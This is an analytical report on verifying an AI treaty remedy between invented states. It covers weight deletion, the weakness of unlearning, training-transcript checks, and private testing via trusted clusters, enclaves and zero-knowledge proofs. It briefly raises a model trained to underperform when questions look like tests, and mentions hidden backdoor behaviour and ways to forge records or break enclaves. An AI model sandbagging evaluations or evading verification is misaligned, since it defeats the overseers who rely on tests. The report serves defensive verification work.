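A model with one trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so State A's 10,000 chips together have 800 terabytes. Sending that much random data over one link of 100 gigabits a second takes 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours.

The servers also contain ordinary memory and drives. The table assumes each server has 2 terabytes of memory and 30 terabytes of drive storage, which is close to Nvidia's design for eight H100s.

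| Storage in State A's cluster | Total size | Time to fill over one 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chips | 800 terabytes | 18 hours |
| Ordinary server memory | 2,500 terabytes | 2.3 days |
| Server drives | 37,500 terabytes | 5 weeks |

The verifier should ask only for samples of the data, because returning all of it would double these times. Generating the filler data on the servers would also avoid a five-week wait for the drives.

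The 18-hour procedure is unnecessary if State A can shut the cluster down under seal, because the chips' memory loses its data without power. The proof is more useful for drives, which keep their data without power, and for servers that have to stay on.

Even if State A wipes the cluster completely, it could have copied the model beforehand. The 2-terabyte model would pass through the same 100-gigabit link in 160 seconds and fit on a single drive. State A's own model, at about 60 gigabytes, would take five seconds. A verifier can prove that a particular device was empty at a particular time, but not that no copy exists elsewhere.

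Better erasure software can't prove that State A has kept no copy of the model. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, observe that it seems impossible to certify that a remote host has not leaked the data it stores. They investigate whether a quantum protocol could make this possible, since unknown quantum states can't be copied perfectly. That limit on copying doesn't help here, because model weights are ordinary data and State A has already had them in readable form.

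### Making a hidden copy harder to keep

Records from before the dispute are the best evidence about copies. Storage systems can log who opened a file, when, and how much data left the machine. State A should list every place that held the weights, including backups, employees' computers and rented servers. If it saved a checkpoint every hour of a 15-day run, the list would include 360 checkpoints. The verifier can then check the logs for copies that the list omits. But administrators can often edit logs, so State A should hand over daily hashes of them from the start of the agreement. Logs also can't reveal a copy made on a machine that State A never declared.

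Limits on outgoing data would slow copying. A cluster used only for training needs to send out very little. At 1 megabit a second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about six months, but copying out State A's 60-gigabyte model would take less than six days. Stretching those six days to a year would require a limit of about 15 kilobits a second, the speed of an early-1990s modem. Inspectors would also have to search people for drives as they left the building.

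A cluster that serves customers has to send out much more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable in and out of a data centre and hashing everything that passes. An auditor could later pick a hash and require State A to submit the underlying data to a secure facility, which would check it without revealing it. If stolen weights made up 1 percent of the recorded traffic, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including some of them. The facility would still have to recognise them, for example by finding that no declared job produces that output.

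The proposal also includes a gateway to block subtler channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of data packets. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would record traffic only after installation, so State A and State B would need to install it before any suspicion arose.

Some of the same engineering already exists for protecting models from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends sites with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and concludes that companies could build them with proven technology. In the invented case, though, the suspect is the owner, State A, which could open a new link itself, so State B would need its own inspectors at the exits.

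Sworn statements are easy to obtain, but their value depends on who signs them. An American executive who lies to the FTC risks prosecution, while an official in State A who lies on orders may risk nothing at home. The agreement could require each party to criminalize false statements about deletion. The engineers who ran the storage systems should sign as well as the head of the laboratory. If the laboratory kept a copy, more people would then have to lie about it, and any of them might later report it.

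State A also needs a reason not to keep a hidden copy. In his working draft, Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: a party that wants to avoid being caught will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden copy is worth $1 billion to State A and has a 10 percent chance of being found, the penalty has to cost State A more than $10 billion. These figures are invented, and a government might not reason in dollars. Still, negotiators should agree in advance on a severe penalty with no time limit, because a copy could be found years later.

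The chance of detection depends on how State A uses the copy. Detection is most likely if State A sells access to the copy or trains a successor from it. A copy left in a safe is almost undetectable but gives State A little benefit while it stays there. Between these extremes, a laboratory could run gpt-oss-120B on a single H100. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for thousands of chips running for months, so the methods could easily miss such a small operation.

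If a suspicious file appears, the verifier has to show that it is the deleted model. Its hash would not match the original's if State A had changed even one weight, so before the deletion the verifier should record the model's answers to a secret set of questions, under conditions that both sides accept. Matching answers from the file would be strong evidence that it is a copy, though further training could make the answers match less closely.

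### Derived models and published weights

The remedy also has to cover the forbidden model's stored outputs. If State A deletes both the original model and its smaller imitation but keeps 10 billion tokens of the original's output, it can train the imitation again in three days. That text takes up about 40 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes a token. If the cluster serves customers, the text could also leave the cluster as ordinary answers to them, without anyone copying the weights.

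To find models derived from the forbidden one, the verifier needs a family tree of State A's models. For each model, State A should declare which weights it started from and where its training data came from, and provide hashes of those weights and data. State A should delete any model fine-tuned from the forbidden weights or trained mainly to imitate the forbidden model's answers. It can keep a lawful model that it used as the starting point for the forbidden one. The case for deleting another model is weaker if the forbidden model only filtered that model's data or helped to write its code. State A could falsify the family tree by leaving out a training set, but the verifier could check some entries by repeating part of the declared training.

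If State A has published the weights, deletion can no longer undo the breach. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama models. Other people hold millions of copies, and a court order to Meta would not bind them. He sees arguments for and against ordering deletion anyway. Deletion might do little to stop the harm, but sparing the company would reward it for spreading the model.

Publishing a model at least removes any doubt between states about whether copies exist. If the model is dangerous in anyone's hands, governments can ban possession and order websites to remove it, but people outside their jurisdiction will keep it.

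Limits on chips might then do more than deletion. The trillion-weight model would fill the memory of 25 H100s, more than the 16 that MIRI's drafts allow anyone to hold without monitoring. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to four would let the model fit on seven chips, usually with some loss of quality. State A's smaller model would fit on 16 chips without any compression.

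## Retraining or altering a model until it complies

Deletion leaves State A without a model to use or sell, so it may offer to replace the forbidden model with a compliant one. It could train a new model from scratch under the rules, go back to a checkpoint from before the breach, or alter the model it has. Researchers call the last option unlearning if the altered model is meant to behave as though it had never learned certain data or skills. Unlearning is usually the cheapest of the three for State A and the hardest for State B to trust.

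### Which breach each offer cures

The table assumes that State A also deletes the old model.

| Breach | Retraining from scratch | Going back to a checkpoint | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run exceeded the compute cap | Yes, if the new run stays under the cap | Yes, if the checkpoint dates from before the run crossed the cap | No |
| State A trained on forbidden data | Yes, if State A leaves the data out | Yes, if the data came later in the run | Only if State A retrains every part that saw the data |
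| The model has a forbidden skill | Usually, if the new data doesn't teach it | Yes, if the skill appeared later | Doubtful, because the skill often returns |
| State A hid the run from the verifier | No | No | No |

Unlearning can't cure a breach of a compute cap, because the cap limits how much computing State A used, not the model's knowledge. If State A removed all knowledge of biology from its model, the run would still have used 5e24 FLOP. The removal would add to the total, because fine-tuning also counts under MIRI's draft treaty.

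Going back to an earlier checkpoint can cure the breach. State A's run crossed the cap after about 70 hours. If State A saved a checkpoint every hour, it could return to the one from hour 64, which took about 9.1e23 FLOP, and use the remaining 9e22 FLOP to finish training. The result would probably be weaker than a model planned for that size, because developers usually shrink the weight updates as a run nears its planned end. State B should also check whether the run was lawful up to hour 64. If State A had hidden the run, almost every checkpoint would come from unlawful training, because the cluster passed the draft's reporting threshold within the first hour.

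With the 1,000 chips and the cap of 5e23 FLOP from the offer described earlier, State A could train a replacement from scratch in about two weeks, for under $700,000 of computing. A bigger concern than the cost is that retraining gives State A a lawful reason to keep its chips busy, and it could use them to continue the forbidden run. State A might also train the replacement on the old model's answers. State B should therefore allow retraining only once it can check what State A is training, and on what data.

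### Retraining only the part that saw the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for removing data. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. Unlearning succeeds only if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the data would have done. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, and so does a cheaper method that they call SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

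1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice.
3. The separate models vote on each answer.
4. To remove an item, the developer goes back to the weights saved before the slice that contains it, and retrains only that model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method removed eight items from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 items from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, removing 39 items was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but a verifier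 would then also need to know what data that model was trained on.

Sharding saves little retraining if the forbidden data is spread across many shards. Eight items scattered at random would affect about seven of 20 shards on average, and 100 items would affect nearly all of them. Removing a whole subject therefore requires nearly full retraining unless the developer planned for it. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to want removed. For example, State A could put sensitive biology papers in one shard, but it would have to do so before training began.

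*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the guarantee also assumes that removal requests don't depend on anything already learned from the model. A verifier who tests the model and then asks State A to remove whatever looks dangerous would break that assumption. Choosing the shards independently of one another makes it possible to extend the guarantee to such requests.

Sharding is a poor fit for large language models, because developers normally train one network on all the data. It also requires combining the outputs of several models, which can be done by vote when they classify photographs, but it is less clear how to do this when they write paragraphs. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) met a similar difficulty with database tasks and had to combine the models in other ways. It classes SISA and full retraining as exact unlearning, and the other methods it compares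 as approximate. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (April 2026) was still testing the idea on image-recognition networks. A state that has already trained one large network will probably have to offer an approximate method.

### Removed abilities often come back

Approximate methods train the existing model a little further. The simplest, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. Developers usually train on ordinary text at the same time to preserve the model's other abilities. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal calculations when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject.

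A model that has lost a fact can give the same answers as one that still holds the fact but fails to state it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell the two apart. They applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. Because the facts were unrelated, retraining on the first group could not teach the model the second, so any accuracy above chance had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

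The researchers tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They set each method so that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5 percent. After the retraining, the models recovered at least 88 percent of their original accuracy on facts from pretraining. Guessing accounts for some of that. If the original model scored 60 percent on a four-choice test, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25 percent by guessing, or 42 percent of the original score. Here, a recovery of 88 percent would mean about four fifths of the knowledge had survived.

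Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed the weakness. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate an ideal model that had never seen the unwanted material, but a few steps of fine-tuning still restored the old ability. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered much of the knowledge that six methods were meant to remove, without any training, by emphasising keywords in the prompt. Methods strong enough to prevent this tended to damage the rest of the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds current methods fragile and identifies sentence structure as a cause of some failures.

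High scores on ordinary tests don't show that a model's forgetting will survive further training. *BLADE* (August 2026) reported a new method that scored 0.970 out of 1 for forgetting selected material while keeping the rest, compared with 0.828 for the best of seven rivals. The test used a model with 3 billion weights and an AI judge. Both methods' scores fell after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten text. This evidence is weaker than Deeb and Roger's, because fine-tuning on the forgotten text can also teach it to the model again.

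Compression can undo unlearning without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined a model that had kept 13 percent of its original knowledge of a set of books. After the researchers stored its weights at lower precision, the figure rose to about 89 percent. *QUAIL* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Compressing weights between −1 and 1 to four bits gives steps of 2/2⁴, or 0.125. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, both values round to 0.25, and the change disappears. Unlearning makes many such small changes because larger ones would damage the model's other abilities.

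With some newer unlearning methods, compressing the model restores less of the removed knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at eight or four bits, though four-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression lowered the measure of remaining knowledge from about 31 to 25 on a set of books but raised it from about 19 to 29 on a set of news articles.

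Two methods try to make unlearning harder to reverse through retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that most unlearning methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal calculations, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. Their method targets minor patterns instead, and they report much better resistance on three datasets. Lee and colleagues apply unlearning first, then use distillation, training a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. At its strongest setting, this was as robust as retraining from scratch with perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing. That comparison came from synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, although the method also helped on a more realistic test of weapons-related knowledge.

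Distillation would be of little use to State A under the draft treaty. For a model trained at the cap of 1e24 FLOP, distillation using 60 to 80 percent of the original training compute would take 6e23 to 8e23 FLOP, at least six times what the draft allows for further training of an existing model. State A would do better to use that compute for a new training run.

If State B considers an unlearning offer at all, it should try to reverse the unlearning on a copy of the model. It could retrain the copy on related facts, compress its weights to four bits and vary the prompts, and test for the forbidden skill each time. If the skill returns, the unlearning failed. If it doesn't, State B knows only that its own attempts failed, and State A's engineers might still succeed because they know the model better and have more time.

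### Leaving the material out from the start

State A can leave dangerous material out of the training data when it trains a new model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with several models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small AI classifier then reviewed documents that contained at least two of the terms. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model did.

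Filtering did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with safeguards added after training. Other researchers had typically undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

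The attack was small by a state's standards, however, taking about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Estimated at six operations per weight per token, it used about 1.3e19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the original training. State A could use almost 800 times as much compute as the attack did before reaching the draft's reporting threshold of 1e22 FLOP. Filtering would slow a state that wanted the skill back but would not stop it if it still had the removed documents.

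The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, reduced this problem. No combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with relevant text in the prompt. State B should therefore ask what documents and search tools State A will connect to the new model, as well as what is in the training data.

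A strict filter may remove useful medical text along with the weapons material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines the unwanted subject to certain weights during training, so that the developer can remove them afterwards. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, removing biology this way kept more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge. *DETER* (2026), from November, describes the method as robust to fine-tuning. It also cites Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents loses less useful knowledge and works better as models grow.

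*DETER* measures how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. A treaty could use the same measure to set a standard, for example by requiring that relearning a forbidden skill take at least a tenth of the original training compute. Nobody has shown that filtering can meet such a standard in a large model.

### A transcript of the training

The verifier cannot tell from the replacement model's weights how State A made them. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on different data can end up with the same weights. The verifier therefore has to check the training itself, using a transcript that contains the data in the order State A used it, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

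*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early version, in which a verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the data with hashes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed this into a full procedure, meant to let companies prove that they had trained a model themselves. Later researchers adapted it to governments that might cheat. For State A's replacement model, it could work like this:

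1. Before training, State A hashes the data, code and settings and gives the hashes to the verifier.
2. A public formula turns the data hashes into a seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the data.
3. State A saves a checkpoint at the end of each short segment of the run and hands over its hash.
4. Once State A has committed to these hashes, the verifier draws some segments at random.
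5. The verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of each drawn segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The last step is re-execution. The results won't match exactly, because chips introduce small rounding differences that grow as training continues. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

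error = 2‖W′ − W‖ / (‖W′ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

V is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the one State A declared for the end, W′ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance. Honest segments fail if the tolerance is too tight, and State A can get false ones accepted if it is too loose. The parties should set it by running the same honest segment many times on both sides' hardware.

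The seed in step 2 prevents State A from inventing a convenient history afterwards. Choi and colleagues calculate it as

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

As in the erasure formula, H is a hash function and ‖ joins values end to end. The items of data are d₁ to dₙ, and r is a number the developer chooses so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. If State A changed a single character in the data, the formula would give a different seed, and therefore a different starting point and order. State A would then need new checkpoints that fitted the new order.

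Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less compute. A model is briefly better at predicting text that it has just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data from the segment before it. They confirmed this on GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Testing a 1 percent sample of the data in every segment takes about 1.3 percent of the original training compute. The test can expose checkpoints that State A invented or declared data that it didn't use, but it can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test.

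State A won't want to reveal its data and weights to State B. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the inspected party hand over only hashes at first, and later load the matching files onto a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured and cut off from outside networks. MIRI's list of ways to check for large-scale training also includes re-running part of a data centre's logged work on mutually trusted hardware. The trusted cluster needs chips similar to State A's, or rounding differences may be too large.

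If State A goes back to an old checkpoint instead of starting afresh, the verifier also needs the transcript of the training that led to it. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust, in which each set of starting weights needs its own proof, going back to the random weights at the start of training. Each added stage makes an honest developer more likely to fail. A developer with a 98 percent chance of passing the check at each of five stages has only about a 90 percent chance of passing them all.

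### How many segments to check

By the same arithmetic as in an erasure proof, if a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose the replacement model has 20 billion weights and State A trains it on 4 trillion tokens. The training run uses 4.8e23 FLOP, just under the lowered cap, and takes two weeks on 1,000 H100s. State A divides the run into 10,000 segments of 400 million tokens. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s, again at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about 20 minutes to repeat one segment.

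Suppose that in 500 segments State A secretly replaces some of the declared data with the forbidden model's answers, so that f is 5 percent. Checking 20 segments would have a 64 percent chance of catching the substitution. Checking 59 would raise the chance to 95 percent and take about 20 hours. The table shows how the work grows when State A cheats in fewer segments.

| False segments | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance | Share of the run repeated | Time on 100 H100s |
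|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 0.05 percent | 2 hours |
| 10 percent | 29 | 0.3 percent | 10 hours |
| 5 percent | 59 | 0.6 percent | 20 hours |
| 1 percent | 299 | 3 percent | 4 days |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 30 percent | 6 weeks |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks in the last row, because a verifier who never draws the same segment twice needs fewer. Even so, random checks are a poor way to find cheating in only ten segments. With 59 checks, the verifier would have a 6 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Those segments would hold 4 billion tokens, which might be enough to teach the new model much of what the old one knew.

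In the worst case, only the first segment is false, because State A declared that the run started from random weights when it started from the forbidden model. A verifier making 299 random checks would have only a 3 percent chance of finding that segment. The verifier should therefore always check the start, which is easy because the seed determines the correct starting weights. Shavit recommends the same rule to catch a developer that declares one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended.

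The verifier should also repeat the segments in which the weights moved unusually far. Choi and colleagues found that adding 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment produced a visible jump, as did adding 5 percent of a different kind (computer code). But they concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape both this check and random sampling.

Re-execution can also give the wrong answer. If it detects only 80 percent of false segments, a verifier who checks 59 segments has a 91 percent chance of catching State A, instead of 95 percent. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails by accident, a verifier who checks 299 has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The verifier should rerun a failed segment on other chips before accusing anyone.

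Shorter segments take less compute to check but need more storage. One checkpoint of the replacement model would take up 240 gigabytes, at 12 bytes per weight to include the extra numbers needed to resume training. All 10,000 would need 2.4 petabytes, about two thirds of the drive space in the servers that State A keeps. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes a way to store less. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer commits to all the checkpoints with a single combined hash. A random draw then selects the segments to keep, and the developer deletes the rest. State A could do this daily and store less than 200 terabytes at a time, plus the selected segments. However, the verifier could not check a deleted segment if a whistleblower later raised doubts about it.

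### Forged records

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that someone with a finished model could produce a false training record that passed the 2021 proof-of-learning check, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. This was partly because the verifier checked only the largest changes to the weights, so a cheat could influence which segments it examined. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works.

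Developers can also forge evidence about training data. Choi and colleagues cite experiments on small networks in which forged transcripts supported false claims about the training set. A developer could use such a transcript to claim that it had removed data when it had not changed the model at all.

The main defence is to make the developer commit earlier. Fang and colleagues consider commitments promising, and Choi and colleagues argue that fixing the random seed and data order in advance rules out the known forgeries that rely on choosing them afterwards. Their other tests caught simulated attacks that joined two runs or invented intermediate checkpoints. Selecting segments at random prevents a cheating developer from influencing which ones the verifier examines. Shavit adds that verifiers can keep some tests secret, since State A has to commit to its transcript before it knows how they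 will examine it.

These replies make cheating harder but don't rule it out. The 2021 procedure was designed to catch a cheat who wanted to avoid the cost of training, but a state might pay twice that cost to hide a forbidden model. Choi and colleagues tested models at most a twentieth the size of State A's replacement. They acknowledge that their tests would miss small additions of data, slight weight changes that plant a hidden behaviour, and perhaps a developer that misreports its settings. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool re-execution as an open research problem.

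Reinforcement learning is a larger gap, because the model generates its own data during training and State A can't commit to that data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't cover it, but they suggest a variant for data that arrives in large batches, in which the developer calculates a new seed for each batch before training on it. State A could collect the model's attempts in batches and hash each batch the same way, but nobody has shown that this would stop a determined cheat. Until someone does, State B could ask State A to leave reinforcement learning out of the replacement model, though this would make the model considerably less useful.

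State B should accept a checkpoint from the suspected run only if hashes from before the dispute cover it, and should otherwise insist on retraining from scratch. Without those hashes, State A would have had weeks to construct a history for the checkpoint. Retraining avoids this problem because State A can hand over its hashes before the first step.

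## Verifying a model that the inspector may not see

Suppose State A has trained the replacement model, which has 20 billion weights. It sells online access to the model, and its armed forces use it too. State A calls the weights a military secret and won't show them to State B. State B still needs to know whether the file it tests is the model that State A uses, since State A could otherwise pass the test with a harmless substitute. It also needs to know whether that model lacks the forbidden skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues also treat checking where a model and its outputs came from as a separate task from checking the model's properties.

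*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. The Safe AI Forum published the paper in November, and its authors include American and Chinese researchers. Judging by their names, oversight-based approaches would cover tests that inspectors supervise, on a trusted cluster or through the online service. Zero-knowledge proofs would be proof-based, and protected enclaves inside chips would be infrastructure-based. Shih and colleagues consider the approaches complementary. They add that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

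### Why the answer may be only yes or no

Although State B can't read the weights, a computer can read them and output a result. If the result is only yes or no, it carries at most one bit of information. The replacement model's weights contain 320 billion bits, so State B couldn't copy them from that result.

If State B wrote the test program, it could still use the program to steal a small secret, such as a stored encryption key. Each test could report one bit of the key instead of the test result, so 256 tests would reveal a 256-bit key, which is a common type. State A therefore has to read the program before it runs, and the agreement has to limit the number of tests. The program could also send a signal by finishing early or late, so the computer should release every result at a fixed time.

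Full answers could leak much more than a score. A four-digit score carries about 13 bits, while full answers to 10,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, would give State B 10 million tokens of the model's output. That might be enough to train another model in a narrow skill. The answers might also contain passages from secret training data, or show what the armed forces use the model for.

State B also has reason to keep its test questions secret. If State A saw them, it could train the model to fail them. Good questions about weapons would also show State A what State B's experts know.

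State A can't tell from a yes-or-no result whether a failure was fair, so the two sides should agree on the pass mark in advance and allow one retest with new questions. Suppose the test has 200 questions with four choices each. A model that knows none of the answers would get about 50 right by guessing. If the pass mark is set at fewer than 75 correct answers, that model would fail less than once in 10,000 tests, and a model that knows 60 percent of the answers would almost never pass.

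However, State A may have trained the model to answer badly whenever a question looks like a test. State B should therefore also fine-tune a copy to try to restore the skill, and then give the copy the same kind of test. The program can do this without showing anyone the weights and still report only yes or no.

### Tests on a trusted cluster

The simplest place to run such a test is a trusted cluster, which could be a few servers in a room that both states guard. State A brings the weights on an encrypted drive and State B brings its questions. When the test is over, only the result leaves the room.

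It is difficult to find servers that both states trust. State B might have altered a chip to keep a copy of the weights, or State A might have altered one to report a false pass. Random selection makes such cheating riskier. The two states could buy ten servers, let each side take four at random to dismantle, and put the last two in the room. If State A had altered five of the ten, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that all four of State B's servers were unaltered. If State A had altered just one, that server would have a 20 percent chance of ending up in the room.

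This assumes that State B would recognise an altered chip when it took one apart. According to Baker and colleagues, comparing a scanned chip with its published design is an unsolved problem, and trusted clusters themselves still have to be built.

At $31,000 a chip, ten servers with eight H100s each would cost a modest sum, about $2.5 million, most of it for machines that the two sides take apart. Running the 200 questions would take minutes. Trying to restore the skill, on the scale of the attempt by O'Brien and colleagues, would take about half a day on one server. Guarding the room and agreeing on its design would probably take far longer than the tests.

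### Tests inside a protected enclave

An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that runs a program on encrypted data, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens there. State A could then run the test in its own data centre:

1. State A loads the encrypted weights and the agreed test program into the enclave.
2. The chip hashes both and runs the program.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the result with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
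4. State B checks the signature and compares the hash of the weights with the one State A handed over earlier.

Verification with secure enclaves is fast, and the hardware is already on sale, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the enclave (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Xia and colleagues also describe a system that uses enclaves sparingly. It saves intermediate results while a model is being fine-tuned and later repeats a random sample of the work in an enclave. Saving the results adds 11 to 36 percent to the cost of training.

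Enclaves protect data well against a dishonest employee or a hacker, but State A is a much stronger opponent because it owns the machine and can spend months alone with it in a government laboratory. Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze. Academic teams have broken enclaves on ordinary server processors by intercepting traffic to the memory or by measuring side effects such as timing. If State A extracted a signing key, it could sign a false result for any model.

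State A may not trust the manufacturer either. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. A Chinese laboratory might refuse to put its best model in an American enclave, and an American laboratory would surely refuse to use a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues warn that untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for any check built into chips, and that insecure chips may need replacing.

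An enclave is more useful inside a trusted cluster. There, guards would keep State A from tampering with the chip, and the encryption would make it harder for State B to copy the weights if it had smuggled a device into the room.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, State A could run the test on its own machines without State B having to trust those machines or their maker. State A would send the result with a proof, which is a file that State B's computer can usually check within seconds. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) supports cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Dong is an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the idea has backers in China as well as in the West.

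The method relies on random checks that a cheat can't prepare for. A simpler check of the same kind works on matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. Suppose State A claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C, and each has 10,000 rows and columns. State B picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether:

A(Br) = Cr

Working out AB in full takes a trillion multiplications, but this check takes only 300 million. If any number in C is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail, provided State B picks r from a large enough range.

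In this simple version, State B would see all three matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, State A commits to the weights, then proves statements about them without revealing them. The software rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. To check a long sum, State B sends a random number in each round, and each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, State A proves that each input appears with its output in an agreed table.

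All this takes State A a lot of computation. AI chips are built for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but some proof systems use 256-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation as well as the final answer.

### What the proofs cost

Baker and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 13 billion weights, proving an inference takes about 500,000 times as long as running it. At that rate, a test that took 40 seconds to run would take almost eight months to prove.

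Newer figures are much lower. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 249 to 341 times the ordinary calculation for one layer of a model with 7 billion weights. Among the published systems they compared, the overhead ranged from about 10 to 1,000 times where a baseline was given. The ratio depends heavily on the baseline, because a chip handles many tokens at once far more efficiently than one at a time. Proving time is therefore a better guide for State A. The table gives figures that Xia and colleagues measured or collected.

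| System | Model size | What State A could prove | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | The model's response to a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia chip |
| zkLLM, as Xia and colleagues ran it | 7 billion | The same | About 25 minutes, estimated from one layer |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One step of fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens | 5.5 minutes on one A100 |
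| DeepProve | 270 million | A whole written answer | 86 tokens a minute on an ordinary server |
| Attestable | 31 billion | A written answer | 53 tokens a second on one H100, according to the company |

If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, proving the answers of State A's model to the 200 multiple-choice questions would take between three and ten days on one A100, assuming each question filled 2,048 tokens, which is quite practical. Proving 200 written answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about four months at DeepProve's speed. Proving an attempt to restore the skill with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take more than five weeks, even for a model of 13 billion weights. State A could shorten these times by using more chips. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, separate machines can prove a model's layers in parallel, and checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes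 about 22 milliseconds.

Attestable's figure would completely change this assessment, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. noze notes that by 12 August the company had not released anything that would let others repeat the test or said which proof system it used.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is the closest match to State B's problem. It lets a developer prove how well a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor picks, and the same method can handle safety tests. Xia and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for 512 tokens with a model of 13 billion weights. The benchmarks used synthetic inputs, so they show how much computation the proof needs but not whether a real safety test would work.

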